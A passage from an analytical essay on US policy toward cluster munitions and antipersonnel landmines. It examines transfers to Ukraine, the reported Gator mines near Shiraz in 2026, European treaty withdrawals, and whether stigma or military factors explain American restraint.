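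In 2008 the United States had a policy of staying away from any meeting held solely to encourage signatures of the cluster munition ban, but its allies still reacted to its own position on the weapons. Gates's promise to limit use after 2018 first met with a cool response in Germany, judging by the title of the US Embassy Berlin's *Germany "Disappointed" with New U.S. Position on Cluster Munitions* (2008). The next year an official told the embassy that most countries, including Germany, were pleased with the changes (US Embassy Berlin 2009). American diplomats were clearly collecting these opinions, but that alone does not show that the opinions shaped the policy. According to The Monitor, after the Pentagon dropped the deadline, the Congressional Research Service suggested in 2019 that Congress consider how other countries would see the reversal.

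Members of the Oslo treaty, which bans cluster munitions, had more success when the United States needed their agreement. In 2011 it backed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones. American officials said the protocol would cover large stocks that the Oslo treaty did not. About 50 states opposed it, fearing that it would legitimise the remaining weapons. Norway had already resisted any wording that appeared to do so, and German officials had wanted to use the Oslo treaty's definition. Decisions required consensus, a rule that usually protects the major military powers, so the opponents were able to block the protocol, and the United States did not get an international agreement approving its newer weapons.

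The members could block that text with little risk to themselves, but criticising an ally in wartime was harder. Human Rights Watch counted more than two dozen world leaders who expressed concern when the United States announced the transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023) observed that some of the criticism was indirect. Many of the governments that disapproved of the shells also wanted the United States to keep arming Ukraine, and they did not insist that its aid exclude them.

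## What happened when the weapons were wanted again?

Between 2010 and 2022 American forces fought insurgents and the Islamic State, mostly with guided bombs, and lost little by doing without mines and cluster munitions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought back the kind of war that suits both weapons, with long front lines, massed artillery and infantry attacking across open ground. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders themselves faced missile launchers that drove between tunnels and firing points, a target that suits mines.

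### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

The Biden administration withheld cluster shells from Ukraine for more than a year before approving the first on 7 July 2023. Ukrainian officials had pleaded with Washington for months before Türkiye began sending them Cold War-era cluster shells in late 2022, according to Proto Thema's *Turkey is sending Cold War era cluster bombs to Ukraine* (2023), which relays reporting by the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

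When his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the decision, he accepted that unexploded submunitions would threaten civilians and said the administration had delayed the decision for as long as it could for that reason. He weighed this against the harm to civilians if Russian troops took more territory because Ukraine had run out of ammunition. American factories could not yet make enough ordinary 155-millimetre shells, so the cluster shells would fill the gap until production rose. Ukraine had promised in writing to use them carefully, and it would be firing them on its own land, where Russia had been using cluster munitions since the start of the invasion.

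Campaigners replied the same day in a statement published by Common Dreams (2023). They said this family of munitions had a dud rate of 6% or more, above the 1% limit in American law. The Pentagon claimed a much lower rate for the shells it had picked, but that rate was also above the limit.

Sullivan justified the transfers as a response to a temporary shortage, but they continued for at least 15 months. The Turkish news site bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine US Congress records show* counts at least seven transfers that the United States announced between July 2023 and October 2024. They eventually included ballistic missiles as well as artillery shells. The administration never disclosed the total quantity, so the number of submunitions it supplied is not publicly known.

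Some members of the House tried to stop the transfers. On 13 July 2023, the House voted 276 to 147 against a proposal by Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, to bar cluster munitions for Ukraine. Those in favour were 98 Republicans and 49 Democrats. A second attempt that September, on the defence spending bill, failed by 269 to 160. Both margins were wider than in 2016, when a ban on transfers to Saudi Arabia came within 12 votes of passing.

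The difference suggests that many legislators judge a transfer by who receives the weapons. But the 2023 votes are a poor measure of how members felt about cluster munitions. Greene opposed military aid to Ukraine in general, and some of her supporters would have voted against sending it anything. Members who disliked the weapon also had a reason to vote against her proposal, since it applied only to Ukraine, a country under invasion.

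### Antipersonnel mines for a treaty member

In November 2024 Biden approved sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines, a sharper break than sending the cluster shells had been. The United States had to set aside its own 2022 policy to send the mines. Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to acquire antipersonnel mines, so it had to violate the treaty to receive them. It had broken no treaty by accepting the shells because it has never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

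Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, said that Russia had changed tactics and now sent infantry on foot ahead of its armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow them. American officials said the mines were non-persistent and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in populated areas. Ukraine received mines in November and again in December, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

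Defenders of the transfer said self-destruct mechanisms made these mines safer. FCNL argues in *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021, since updated) that such mechanisms often fail and leave mines dangerous for decades. It is hard to accept that these mines stay that dangerous for decades, because they cannot fire once the battery is flat. A mine that fails to self-destruct is still a hazard to anyone who finds it, though a smaller one than a persistent mine.

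The announcement came five days before members of the Mine Ban Treaty opened a review conference in Cambodia, where campaigners protested against it. Ten years earlier, Obama's officials had used another review conference to announce new limits on American mines. Biden's officials evidently knew the decision would be embarrassing, but they went ahead because Ukraine was losing ground.

### The Turkish stockpile

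Trump's second administration has also approved a large transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine, this time from another country's stocks. States that buy American weapons generally need American consent to pass them on. On 3 August 2026 the State Department notified Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye transfer 12 rocket launchers, 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 M509A1 artillery shells to Ukraine. According to the notice, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the weapons would go through three Turkish companies, two American ones and a Bulgarian one.

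Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) adds 70 M39 ballistic missiles to the list. The notice for the rockets and shells does not mention them, but a second notice that the State Department sent at the same time probably covers them. That notice is for equipment with an original value of about $28 million, which would be $400,000 a missile.

| Munition | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
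|---|---|---|---|
| M39 missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M509A1 shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |
| All three | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 |

Firing all of these would leave about 100,000 duds even at the export law's 1% limit, and about 600,000 at the 6% rate that campaigners cited in 2023. The published notice gives no dud rate and says only that the government considered human rights, arms control, and political, military and economic factors.

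The launchers, rockets and shells originally cost $256 million, which press reports commonly give as the value of the deal. Ukraine will presumably pay much less for munitions this old. The label "American-made" can also mislead, because Türkiye produced some of the munitions itself under American licences that date from 1987, as Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* notes.

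The State Department gave two motives for the transfer: Türkiye wants to stop spending money on old stock, and Ukraine wants more firepower. It added that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". Ukraine has them partly because the Biden administration sent them, so the earlier transfers now help justify the new one.

Congress had 15 days to object. Both chambers were in recess (Komersant Ukrainian, *Ukraine is purchasing missiles and other U.S. weapons from Turkey*, 2026), and the period passed without formal opposition. Russia called for a halt to the sale. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said afterwards that talks on the sale were continuing, while unnamed Turkish officials denied that two of the listed companies were involved. There is therefore a record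 of American consent but none of the weapons being delivered.

The route raises the same legal problem as the earlier shipments through Germany. Bulgaria belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as noted in a footnote to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the campaigners' yearly report. A Bulgarian firm that brokers or carries the weapons could put its government in breach of the convention's ban on transfer or assistance.

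Euromaidan Press objects that blocking the transfer would limit only the side under attack, because Ukraine depends on partners who can refuse it weapons, while Russia needs nobody's permission. This is a serious argument about fairness between the two armies. However, it does not address the danger to Ukrainians who will farm the land afterwards, and it would justify almost any weapon that Russia also uses.

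### A new shell from Israel

The shells for Ukraine came from old American stocks, and the United States could have sent them without ever buying replacements. In September 2025 the Pentagon began restocking by signing a contract with Tomer, an arms company owned by the Israeli state, for a new 155-millimetre cluster shell called the XM1208. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed the deal and put it at $210 million over three years. The contract's ceiling is reportedly $829.1 million, so the Army could buy far more without a new contract.

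According to The Intercept, this was the Pentagon's largest purchase from an Israeli company in 18 years of available records. The department bought the weapons without competition, using a "public interest" exception in contracting law, which Congress had recently loosened for deals involving Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel.

Pressure from investors led a private company to cancel the shell but did not stop a state-owned one from taking it up. IMI Systems, an Israeli state company, designed the shell as the M999 after the criticism of Israel's cluster attacks on Lebanon in 2006. The private firm Elbit bought IMI in 2018. Investors from countries in the Convention on Cluster Munitions objected, and Elbit cancelled the M999 and promised to make no cluster weapons. But the Israeli government had set up Tomer the same year and placed no such restriction on it. Tomer was state-owned, so it had no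 foreign shareholders to lose, and an American order worth more than its previous year's sales of $173 million gave it a reason to make the shell. An Army publication from 2024 still lists Elbit as a production partner, and neither Elbit nor the Army would tell The Intercept whether that was true.

The United States once helped to close the cluster munition industry by making sales hard to approve. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons, but Mines Action Canada reports that production has now resumed under the American contract.

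Each XM1208 releases nine submunitions, which burst in the air and throw out 1,200 tungsten fragments apiece. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions only if it also meets four other conditions. One is that each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, and nine of those would take up at least 36 of the roughly 45 kilograms that a 155-millimetre shell weighs in total. Another is that each must detect and engage a single target, as the submunitions of the Swedish BONUS shell do with sensors. Nothing in the Army's description of the XM1208 suggests such a sensor. Its submunitions spray an area with fragments, so the shell falls under the ban.

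The XM1208 is still much less dangerous after it is fired than the shells it will replace. If exactly 1% of the submunitions in each type of shell failed, 10,000 M483A1s would leave 8,800 duds and 10,000 XM1208s would leave 900. An Army spokesman told *The Intercept* that the XM1208 had passed all its tests and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. It is not known whether it will do as well in combat. Photographs published by *The Guardian* suggest that Israel fired M999 shells in Lebanon during its recent war with Hezbollah, but the munitions analyst N.R. Jenzen-Jones said there was no public data on how many submunitions failed.

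The Pentagon also wants these weapons made in the United States, and in December 2025 it surveyed possible American producers. Handicap International reports no sign of new American production so far, but finds signs that the United States plans it. New production would end a gap dating from 2007, when the Pentagon last budgeted for new cluster munitions.

Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) places the purchase in a wider change under Trump. Hegseth had lifted most of the landmine limits in December 2025. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 no longer explicitly listed human rights or reducing civilian harm as considerations, and an executive order of 6 February told officials to favour arms sales that benefit American manufacturers. But the shell predates these changes. The American military began testing the M999 in 2017, and the Army had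 adopted it as the XM1208 by 2024, under Biden. Administrations of both parties had maintained the requirement for a modern cluster shell, and the second Trump administration placed the order.

### The mines near Shiraz

On 26 March 2026, about a month into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, the Iranian news agency Tasnim accused the United States of scattering explosives over villages south of Shiraz. It described them as packages somewhat larger than tuna cans. Photographs appeared to show BLU-91/B mines, the anti-vehicle part of the American Gator system.

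Four munitions experts who examined the images for *The Washington Post* agreed on the identification, according to the *Post*'s report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces*. Bellingcat, the open-source investigators who first reported the images, matched a video to the village of Kafari. The video showed at least three mines about two kilometres from the entrance to what is reportedly an underground missile base. The *Post* put the distance to one of several missile sites in the area at about three miles. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist and activist who filmed there, said he saw four mines in total.

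The United States is the only participant in the war known to own these mines. American firms developed them after the United States had stopped arming Iran, and Bellingcat found no record of any transfer to Israel. The square casing around each mine also suggests that airplanes dropped them, because the related mines that the Army lays from helicopters and trucks do not have it.

In *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) also found a plausible military purpose for the mines. Iran was still firing missiles after weeks of bombing, and its launchers had to drive out of tunnels to do so. Mines on the roads could disable a launcher or confine it to a smaller area, where aircraft could find it more easily. The mines would also hinder the heavy machinery that Iran needed to reopen bombed tunnel entrances.

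This evidence calls for caution because Iranian officials accompanied Lascaris, who was in the country with their government's permission, and Iranian state media supplied many of the other images. Altman and colleagues thought it unlikely that Iran had real Gator mines, but could not rule out that it had made copies and planted them as propaganda.

American photographs make this less likely. On 4 April Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, released pictures of F-16 fighters refuelling on their way through its area two days earlier. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified the four weapons under each aircraft as CBU-89s, the unguided bombs that dispense Gator mines. If the identification is right, American aircraft were carrying Gator during the campaign, although the photographs postdate the mines at Kafari and so do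 not show who dropped them. Together with the mines on the ground, the photographs make American use very probable.

It would be the first known American use of scatterable anti-vehicle mines since the Gulf War in 1991, though there were unconfirmed reports of use in Afghanistan in 2001. Iranian state media said at least one person had died and others were injured. Witnesses told Lascaris that the dead man was a 31-year-old father. A BLU-91/B can explode if someone moves it. The crew dropping it can set it to destroy itself after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and a villager who finds one can't tell which setting they chose.

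Central Command declined to comment. In a letter dated 3 April, Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth 13 questions, including where American forces had used Gator, whether the dispensers held antipersonnel mines and whether anyone had warned civilians. It requested a reply by 17 April, but there appears to have been no public answer. The question about warnings is the most important legally, because the Amended Mines Protocol requires warnings where circumstances permit.

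### Were there antipersonnel mines too?

The early images showed no antipersonnel mines. The two types are easy to tell apart because the antipersonnel BLU-92/B has four ports on top that shoot out tripwires, while the top of the anti-vehicle BLU-91/B is flat. A standard Gator load covers about 650 by 200 metres, and nearly a quarter of its mines are antipersonnel. If a standard load fell on Kafari and the four mines Lascaris saw were a random sample of it, there was about one chance in three that all four would be anti-vehicle mines. His visit alone is therefore weak evidence that no antipersonnel mines were dropped. Their absence from the early images is stronger evidence, because Iranian authorities had every reason to publicise a tripwire mine if they found one.

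Landmine Monitor 2026, which campaigners published on 24 November, is consistent with this. The Associated Press summary, carried by ABC News, lists Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as the states with new use of antipersonnel mines, but not the United States. That omission is not evidence against American use of Gator, because the finding covers only antipersonnel mines.

The Air Force could have loaded dispensers with anti-vehicle mines alone. Altman and colleagues note that the military has at least tested such a version, and The Aviationist suggests that someone may have removed the antipersonnel mines to reduce the danger to civilians. That would be the best sign in this period that the ban on antipersonnel mines still influenced American commanders, because Hegseth's interim policy no longer required them to leave those mines out. But planners may have left them out because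 tripwires do nothing to stop a missile launcher, or because they wanted as many anti-vehicle mines as the dispenser could carry. No American official has said which load the aircraft dropped, or why.

### "Inherently indiscriminate"

Nine days before the images from Kafari appeared, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel. He called them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). Under the interim landmine policy, Cooper was also the officer who could authorise mines in Iran.

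Iran had fired ballistic missiles with cluster warheads into populated areas, and Human Rights Watch thought some of these attacks might be war crimes. Cooper condemned the weapon itself, as supporters of the Convention on Cluster Munitions do, though he could have condemned only the attacks on civilians. Taken literally, his words imply that American stockpiles are unlawful, because the general laws of war forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons, a rule the Pentagon accepts.

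Cooper's comment contradicts American policy, which still lets commanders use cluster munitions, including old ones with dud rates above 1%. The Army had also ordered new shells six months before he spoke. Later events don't support Human Rights Watch's suggestion that his comment could reflect a shift in how the military sees these weapons. In August the State Department approved the transfer from Türkiye, which includes M39 missiles that scatter 950 submunitions each.

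The remark is better evidence of how the stigma works for a state outside the treaty. Cooper expected his audience to see cluster munitions as shameful and used that against an enemy. Apparently, he either did not expect anyone to hold his own government to the same standard or did not mind if they did.

American forces may have used cluster munitions in Iran as well. Handicap International mentions reports that Israel, the United States or both used them there, but says researchers could not verify the reports. The 2009 strike in Yemen therefore remains the last confirmed American use.

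### A vote at the United Nations and a freeze on aid

In December 2025 the United States voted against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions for the first time since the resolution began in 2015. Russia cast the only other vote against. Handicap International counts 138 states in favour, while the convention's secretariat counts 131, perhaps because some delegations recorded their votes late. The 138 include 25 states that, like the United States, have not joined the convention.

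The resolution is not binding, so the American vote changed no rule. The vote is still useful as evidence because the United States could have abstained with little consequence. Earlier administrations had avoided openly opposing the treaty even while they kept their stocks. This one voted no with only Russia, while helping to supply Ukraine with the same weapon for use against the Russian army.

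Washington also cut the aid that previous administrations had pointed to as proof of good faith. A Landmine Monitor researcher quoted by UN News (2025) described a freeze on American funding for the whole mine clearance sector that year. The freeze disrupted clearance in Southeast Asia, and later grant terminations reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. In Laos, the main long-term project to help victims of unexploded ordnance closed.

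### Members leave the treaties

Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. Its parliament had approved the withdrawal in July 2024, arguing that the country needed every available means to deter Russia.

Lithuania then joined Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland in leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five announced their withdrawals in spring 2025, and these took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They too cited their region's security since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to make antipersonnel mines again, according to FCNL. The treaty had 166 members before the five left, and has 162 now that Lebanon has joined.

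UN officials and many governments criticised the withdrawals when members met in Geneva that December. Abramson reports that Prince Mired of Jordan, the treaty's special envoy, warned that the treaty could lose its "teeth". But the five countries had followed its rules for leaving.

Ukraine could not leave that way, because a member that withdraws during a war stays bound by the treaty until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the attempt unlawful, and Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls the suspension, along with Ukraine's use of mines, a grave breach. The treaty's text supports these judgments. Members undertake never to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and the rule on wartime withdrawal would be pointless if a government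 could avoid it by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

The suspension mostly formalized what Ukraine was already doing. Ukraine had received American antipersonnel mines eight months before it. Photographs and videos on social media increasingly showed new Ukrainian use of mines, though Human Rights Watch could not establish its scale. Ukraine also appeared to be making its own mines, including some to be laid by drones.

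### Did American conduct contribute?

FCNL argues that American policy is weakening the norm that the treaty's members built. But the memo Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025 cannot have caused the five European states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because all five had already given notice. The American vote at the United Nations also came too late to influence them.

The earlier transfers are a more likely explanation. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions a year after the first American shells reached Ukraine. The five governments moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty within months of the decision to send Ukraine mines. By supplying both weapons, the Biden administration had shown that a democracy could use them in self-defence without losing its allies. Officials in Vilnius or Helsinki who wanted the weapons back could expect less criticism than in 2021.

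None of the five states cited the American example as a reason for leaving. That is only weak evidence that it did not matter, since governments that rely on American protection would be unlikely to blame Washington in public. But the Russian threat explains more of the pattern of departures. Every state that left either treaty lies on or near Russia's border, and no member elsewhere followed, though all of them had seen the same American transfers. If the American example had been enough to make states leave, some in other regions should have left too.

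The threat doesn't fully explain the withdrawals either. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, and the five waited three years after the 2022 invasion before moving to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. During that time they had watched mines slow both armies in Ukraine, and in early 2025 they also had to consider whether Trump would defend them. The United States may therefore have influenced them more by raising doubts about the alliance than by anything it did with mines. Lithuania's first withdrawal fits this account less well, because its parliament acted while Biden was still in office.

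On this evidence, the Russian threat was probably enough to make the five leave, and the American transfers made leaving somewhat easier to defend. Ukraine's case is different because the United States supplied the banned weapon to a treaty member. Ukraine had asked for the mines, and it was already investigating reports that its forces had used antipersonnel mines around Izium in 2022, long before any American ones arrived. It would probably have broken the treaty without the transfer. But the transfer gave it more mines to lay, and made it harder for the United States or any ally that had kept quiet to object when Ukraine declared the treaty suspended.

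## Was it stigma, or would the military have stopped anyway?

The United States sent landmines and cluster munitions to Ukraine when Ukraine was short of shells and losing ground, and it probably dropped mines on Iran when Iran was hiding launchers in tunnels. If restraint ends as soon as a weapon becomes useful, stigma may never have had much to do with it. The armed forces had their own reasons to avoid both weapons, and allies or American law could also have limited their use. Each of these explanations, including stigma, predicts different behavior.

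| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Stigma | Commanders give up banned weapons but keep similar lawful ones, and sometimes go without a weapon they want |
| Low value in the wars actually fought | Use of banned and lawful weapons stops together, and returns with an enemy that suits them |
| Better substitutes | The forces that get guided weapons first give up cluster munitions first |
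| Danger to American troops | Commanders avoid both weapons on ground they mean to cross, whatever the treaties say |
| Coalition convenience | Restraint is greater beside allies in the treaties than alone or beside other non-members |
| Domestic law | Exports stop while American use continues |

Domestic law and the ease of working with allies are explanations that partly depend on stigma. Congress restricted exports after campaigners and Senator Leahy persuaded it that the weapons were unacceptable, and allies raised difficulties because they had joined the treaties. Disapproval can therefore affect American commanders who do not share it. Only the three military reasons would have led to restraint without a campaign against either weapon.

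### The mines no treaty bans

Anti-vehicle mines are a natural comparison because neither treaty bans them. If the Mine Ban Treaty had been the main restraint on American commanders, they could have gone on scattering anti-vehicle mines, but they are not known to have scattered any between 1991 and 2026.

Gator packs anti-vehicle and antipersonnel mines together, so a commander who avoided one type could not use the other. But American forces also had artillery shells that held only anti-vehicle mines. In 2002 GAO counted more than four million of these mines in about 462,000 shells. Commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq were free to fire these shells and apparently never did.

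The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best test, because Iraq had tanks. American forces had at least 90,000 antipersonnel mines in the Gulf region at about that time, according to Small Arms Review, but they are not known to have laid any mines. They were advancing quickly on Baghdad, and mines mostly help an army that is holding ground.

The comparison is less informative about the years that followed. Insurgents had no tanks and often moved on foot, so anti-vehicle mines had few targets while antipersonnel mines might have had many. The record may also be incomplete. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines in Afghanistan* mentions an unconfirmed report that American bombers dropped Gator mines there on 10 October 2001.

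Disapproval of antipersonnel mines may also have spread to mines in general. After the images of anti-vehicle mines from Shiraz appeared, Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said they showed why "decades of work to ban these weapons" must not be undone, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If American officers expected that reaction, stigma could have discouraged them from using lawful anti-vehicle mines too. But a simpler explanation is that they had little need of either type until they had to stop missile launchers on Iranian roads.

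### What an altered Gator would show

Nobody outside the American government knows whether the antipersonnel mines were removed from the Gator dispensers used in Iran. If they were, whether the removal is evidence of stigma would depend on when and why it was done.

If planners removed the antipersonnel mines in March 2026 to respect the treaty's distinction, and not merely because those mines don't stop trucks, that would be the strongest evidence in the American record of stigma on the battlefield. But technicians might have altered the dispensers years earlier, under Obama's or Biden's limits. In that case, the Air Force may simply have used what it had, and the restraint would have resulted from a directive that had since been cancelled. Only a loading order or a legal review from the time could settle the matter.

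### A request refused at Tora Bora

If a commander had asked for one of these weapons with good reason and been refused because of how its use would look, that would be strong evidence for stigma. The closest known case is from December 2001, when American forces believed they had Osama bin Laden surrounded at Tora Bora, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan.

The senior American officer there was a major in Delta Force, an Army commando unit, who later wrote under the name Dalton Fury. He told U.S. Senate staff investigators that he had suggested dropping hundreds of mines on the passes into Pakistan. "First guy blows his leg off, everybody else stops," he said, and aircraft could then find the stranded group by its body heat. His superiors refused. Bin Laden escaped, probably over those passes, and the official history of U.S. Special Operations Command concluded that the Americans there,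 who numbered fewer than 100, had been unable to block the routes.

*Book Reveals Failed Delta Hunt for bin Laden* (2008), a review of Fury's memoir, identifies the mines as Gators. Five dispensers would have been enough, since together they hold 470 mines, 110 of them antipersonnel. American policy also allowed their use, because Clinton's limits exempted mixed systems.

Someone rejected a permitted weapon that might have changed the outcome, but the reason is unknown. Fury said in CBS News' *Elite Officer Recalls Bin Laden Hunt* (2008) that he had "no idea" why, and the military would not tell CBS who had rejected his plans. Fury also said that in his five years with Delta he had not known headquarters to reject a tactical plan before.

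There is good reason to doubt that stigma was the cause. Headquarters also rejected Fury's plan to cross the mountains with oxygen and attack from the Pakistani side, which involved no controversial weapon. The CIA's commander in Afghanistan asked for 800 Army Rangers and did not get them. The general in charge of special operations there feared alienating Afghan allies, and Central Command's deputy commander later said that his superiors had not wanted American troops fighting before Hamid Karzai took office. These concerns about Afghan politics could easily explain why headquarters refused the mines too.

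Special operations troops used an American antipersonnel mine in Afghanistan in 2002 while waiting for a helicopter to pick them up, according to Pentagon records cited in the same *Philadelphia Inquirer* report. This also suggests that there was no absolute prohibition. Tora Bora therefore remains a possible case of restraint that hurt the military effort, and no better battlefield example is known.

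The evidence that stigma mattered is stronger for transfers, because the Biden administration cited the danger to civilians in explaining its long delay in sending Ukraine cluster shells. The military disadvantage fell on Ukraine, and the restraint lasted until ordinary shells ran short.

### What American weapons did to American troops

Commanders had begun to distrust mines before the campaign to ban them started. A senior commander told GAO that no theatre-wide rule restricted mine use in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces still used only about one in twenty of the more than 2.2 million mines they took to the region.

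Part of the reason was the risk to friendly troops. A joint report by the armed services said commanders "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because of it. The Air Force and Navy could not track where their Gator minefields were or how long they would stay live, and Army units advanced into some without knowing they existed. The older mines also had a poor reputation. One officer told the auditors that his unit suffered ten casualties from a single type while training in Germany in 1990.

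Duds from cluster munitions caused similar trouble. The 1st Cavalry Division wanted to run its supply route along 20 miles of ground that American aircraft and rockets had hit. Its tanks got through, but disposal teams needed about five days to clear two lanes for the trucks. Duds also forced an airborne corps to move a command post. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reported that American submunitions killed at least 25 American personnel, compared with 22 in the later audit. Some commanders became reluctant to fire cluster munitions at places their own units would have to cross.

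The mines' effect on Iraq is less clear. No service could identify an Iraqi casualty, destroyed vehicle or blocked movement caused by its mines. The Department of Defense replied that the auditors had relied on doubtful clearance data and treated one war as a test of mines in general. It also objected that mines are meant to stop Scud transporters from moving, not to destroy missiles. That objection is fair, because mines that kept a transporter in hiding would leave no wreck to count. The auditors had not set out to judge whether mines were useful, and the lack of records does not show that the mines failed.

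An Army document quoted in the audit is harder for defenders of scatterable mines to answer. It warned that the mines were unsuitable for blocking roads because they tended to malfunction on hard surfaces. Analysts think Gator was meant to block roads near Shiraz.

Danger to American troops explains the record on mines well, but the record on cluster munitions less well. The experience of 1991 evidently did not deter American forces from using more than 10,000 cluster munitions in 2003, when they again advanced over ground they were shelling.

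### Guided weapons as replacements

The same invasion provides a rough test of the substitutes explanation. The Air Force dropped only about 11% of the cluster munitions that American forces used in Iraq that year, and ground forces probably fired most of the rest. Both worked under the same laws and policies and faced the same public, but the Air Force had a better alternative. Aircraft could drop guided bombs in large numbers, while Army commanders were still asking for a rocket with a single warhead.

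The test is imperfect, because the Air Force had also drawn criticism over Niš in 1999 and may have become more careful. The later record still supports its result. American aircraft fought the Islamic State with guided bombs and, according to the Air Force, no cluster munitions. The Army bought a new cluster shell in 2025, when it was preparing to fight large armies that it did not think single warheads alone could stop.

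Bower would reply that stigma helped to produce the substitutes, since he argues that pressure from campaigners set off the search for alternatives to mines. This is convincing for Spider and other mine replacements, because presidents ordered that search after campaigners pressed for a ban. It is much less convincing for guided bombs, which an air force would have bought without any campaign because they are more accurate.

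### Are mines worth having in Korea?

The military case for mines looks strongest in Korea, where a smaller force would have to hold ground against a larger one. Even there, American officers have disagreed about mines for decades.

The Korean War gave both sides of the debate evidence, showing that mines can delay an army but may end up delaying the one that supplied them. In a 1972 study quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Mine Warfare in Korea*, the analyst Herbert Smith found that both armies used few mines at first and that the United States then became the main supplier to the UN side. After the American landing at Inchon in September 1950, North Korean troops slowed the advance by laying mines they had captured from the Americans.

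Campaigners obtained this study and other Army records on Korea and Vietnam, including casualty statistics and unit reports. Human Rights Watch (1997) said the records showed that officers had doubted the value of antipersonnel mines since at least the Korean War. James Hollingsworth, one of the retired commanders who wrote to Clinton in 1996, thought the records left no case for keeping the mines. In that letter, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the commanders had called the mines "not essential" given the range of other weapons available.

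John Troxell of the US Army War College argued that the reasons for keeping mines in Korea applied to American forces everywhere, so the exception made for Korea should become the general policy. The Wilson Quarterly summarised his article in *Defending Land Mines*.

Both sides chose their evidence with a policy in mind. Campaigners published the Army records to support a ban. The Department of Defense rejected the Gulf War audit and recommended four studies as "rigorous and objective", though it said it might disagree with some of their policy recommendations. Three of the four, from the National Research Council and the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, were about alternatives to antipersonnel mines. The department would have had little reason to look for replacements if it had thought the mines did nothing.

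The most reasonable reading is that antipersonnel mines help a defender who is short of troops and can watch the minefield, but lose value quickly in other kinds of war. American policy closely fits this reading. Presidents gave up the mines almost everywhere and then allowed them again, but none gave them up in Korea. Stigma alone would not explain the exception for Korea, since mines injure people there in the same way as anywhere else.

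### Other states outside the treaties

Several other countries outside the bans have used these weapons, which weakens the case for shared disapproval as an explanation. Russia has used both heavily in Ukraine. India mined its border with Pakistan during their standoff of 2001 and 2002. Israel fired cluster munitions into Lebanon in 2006, and TWZ reported that photographs from the 2026 war appear to show Israeli F-16s carrying them again. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its record is little evidence either way.

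Israel is the most useful comparison because, like the United States, it is a rich democracy with advanced guided weapons. It kept cluster munitions and responded to the criticism over Lebanon with a more reliable cluster shell, much as American officials had promised better fuzes.

Russia, India and Israel all faced an enemy across a land border, while the United States fought overseas against opponents with no comparable air force or artillery. That difference could explain most of the gap in their use of these weapons. Ukraine's case also supports this view, because it used antipersonnel mines when Russia invaded even though it belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty.

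### Did allies make the difference?

Allies' treaty obligations sometimes threatened to complicate American operations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the watchdog group POGO warned that moving mines through Qatar, a possible headquarters for the war, could put Qatar in breach of the Mine Ban Treaty. But the United States already kept antipersonnel mines in several countries that had joined the treaty, and it did not need to move them for the war because it did not plan to use many.

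The two uses since 2008 fit the coalition explanation fairly well. The strike in Yemen used cruise missiles and needed no allied airfield. In Iran the United States fought beside Israel, which has joined neither treaty. But according to The Aviationist, the F-16s that Central Command photographed with Gator dispensers came from Aviano in Italy, which belongs to both treaties. The photographs do not show where crews loaded the weapons. If crews flew the dispensers out of a member state, allied law was a weaker barrier than American diplomats had feared in 2008.

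### What officials say

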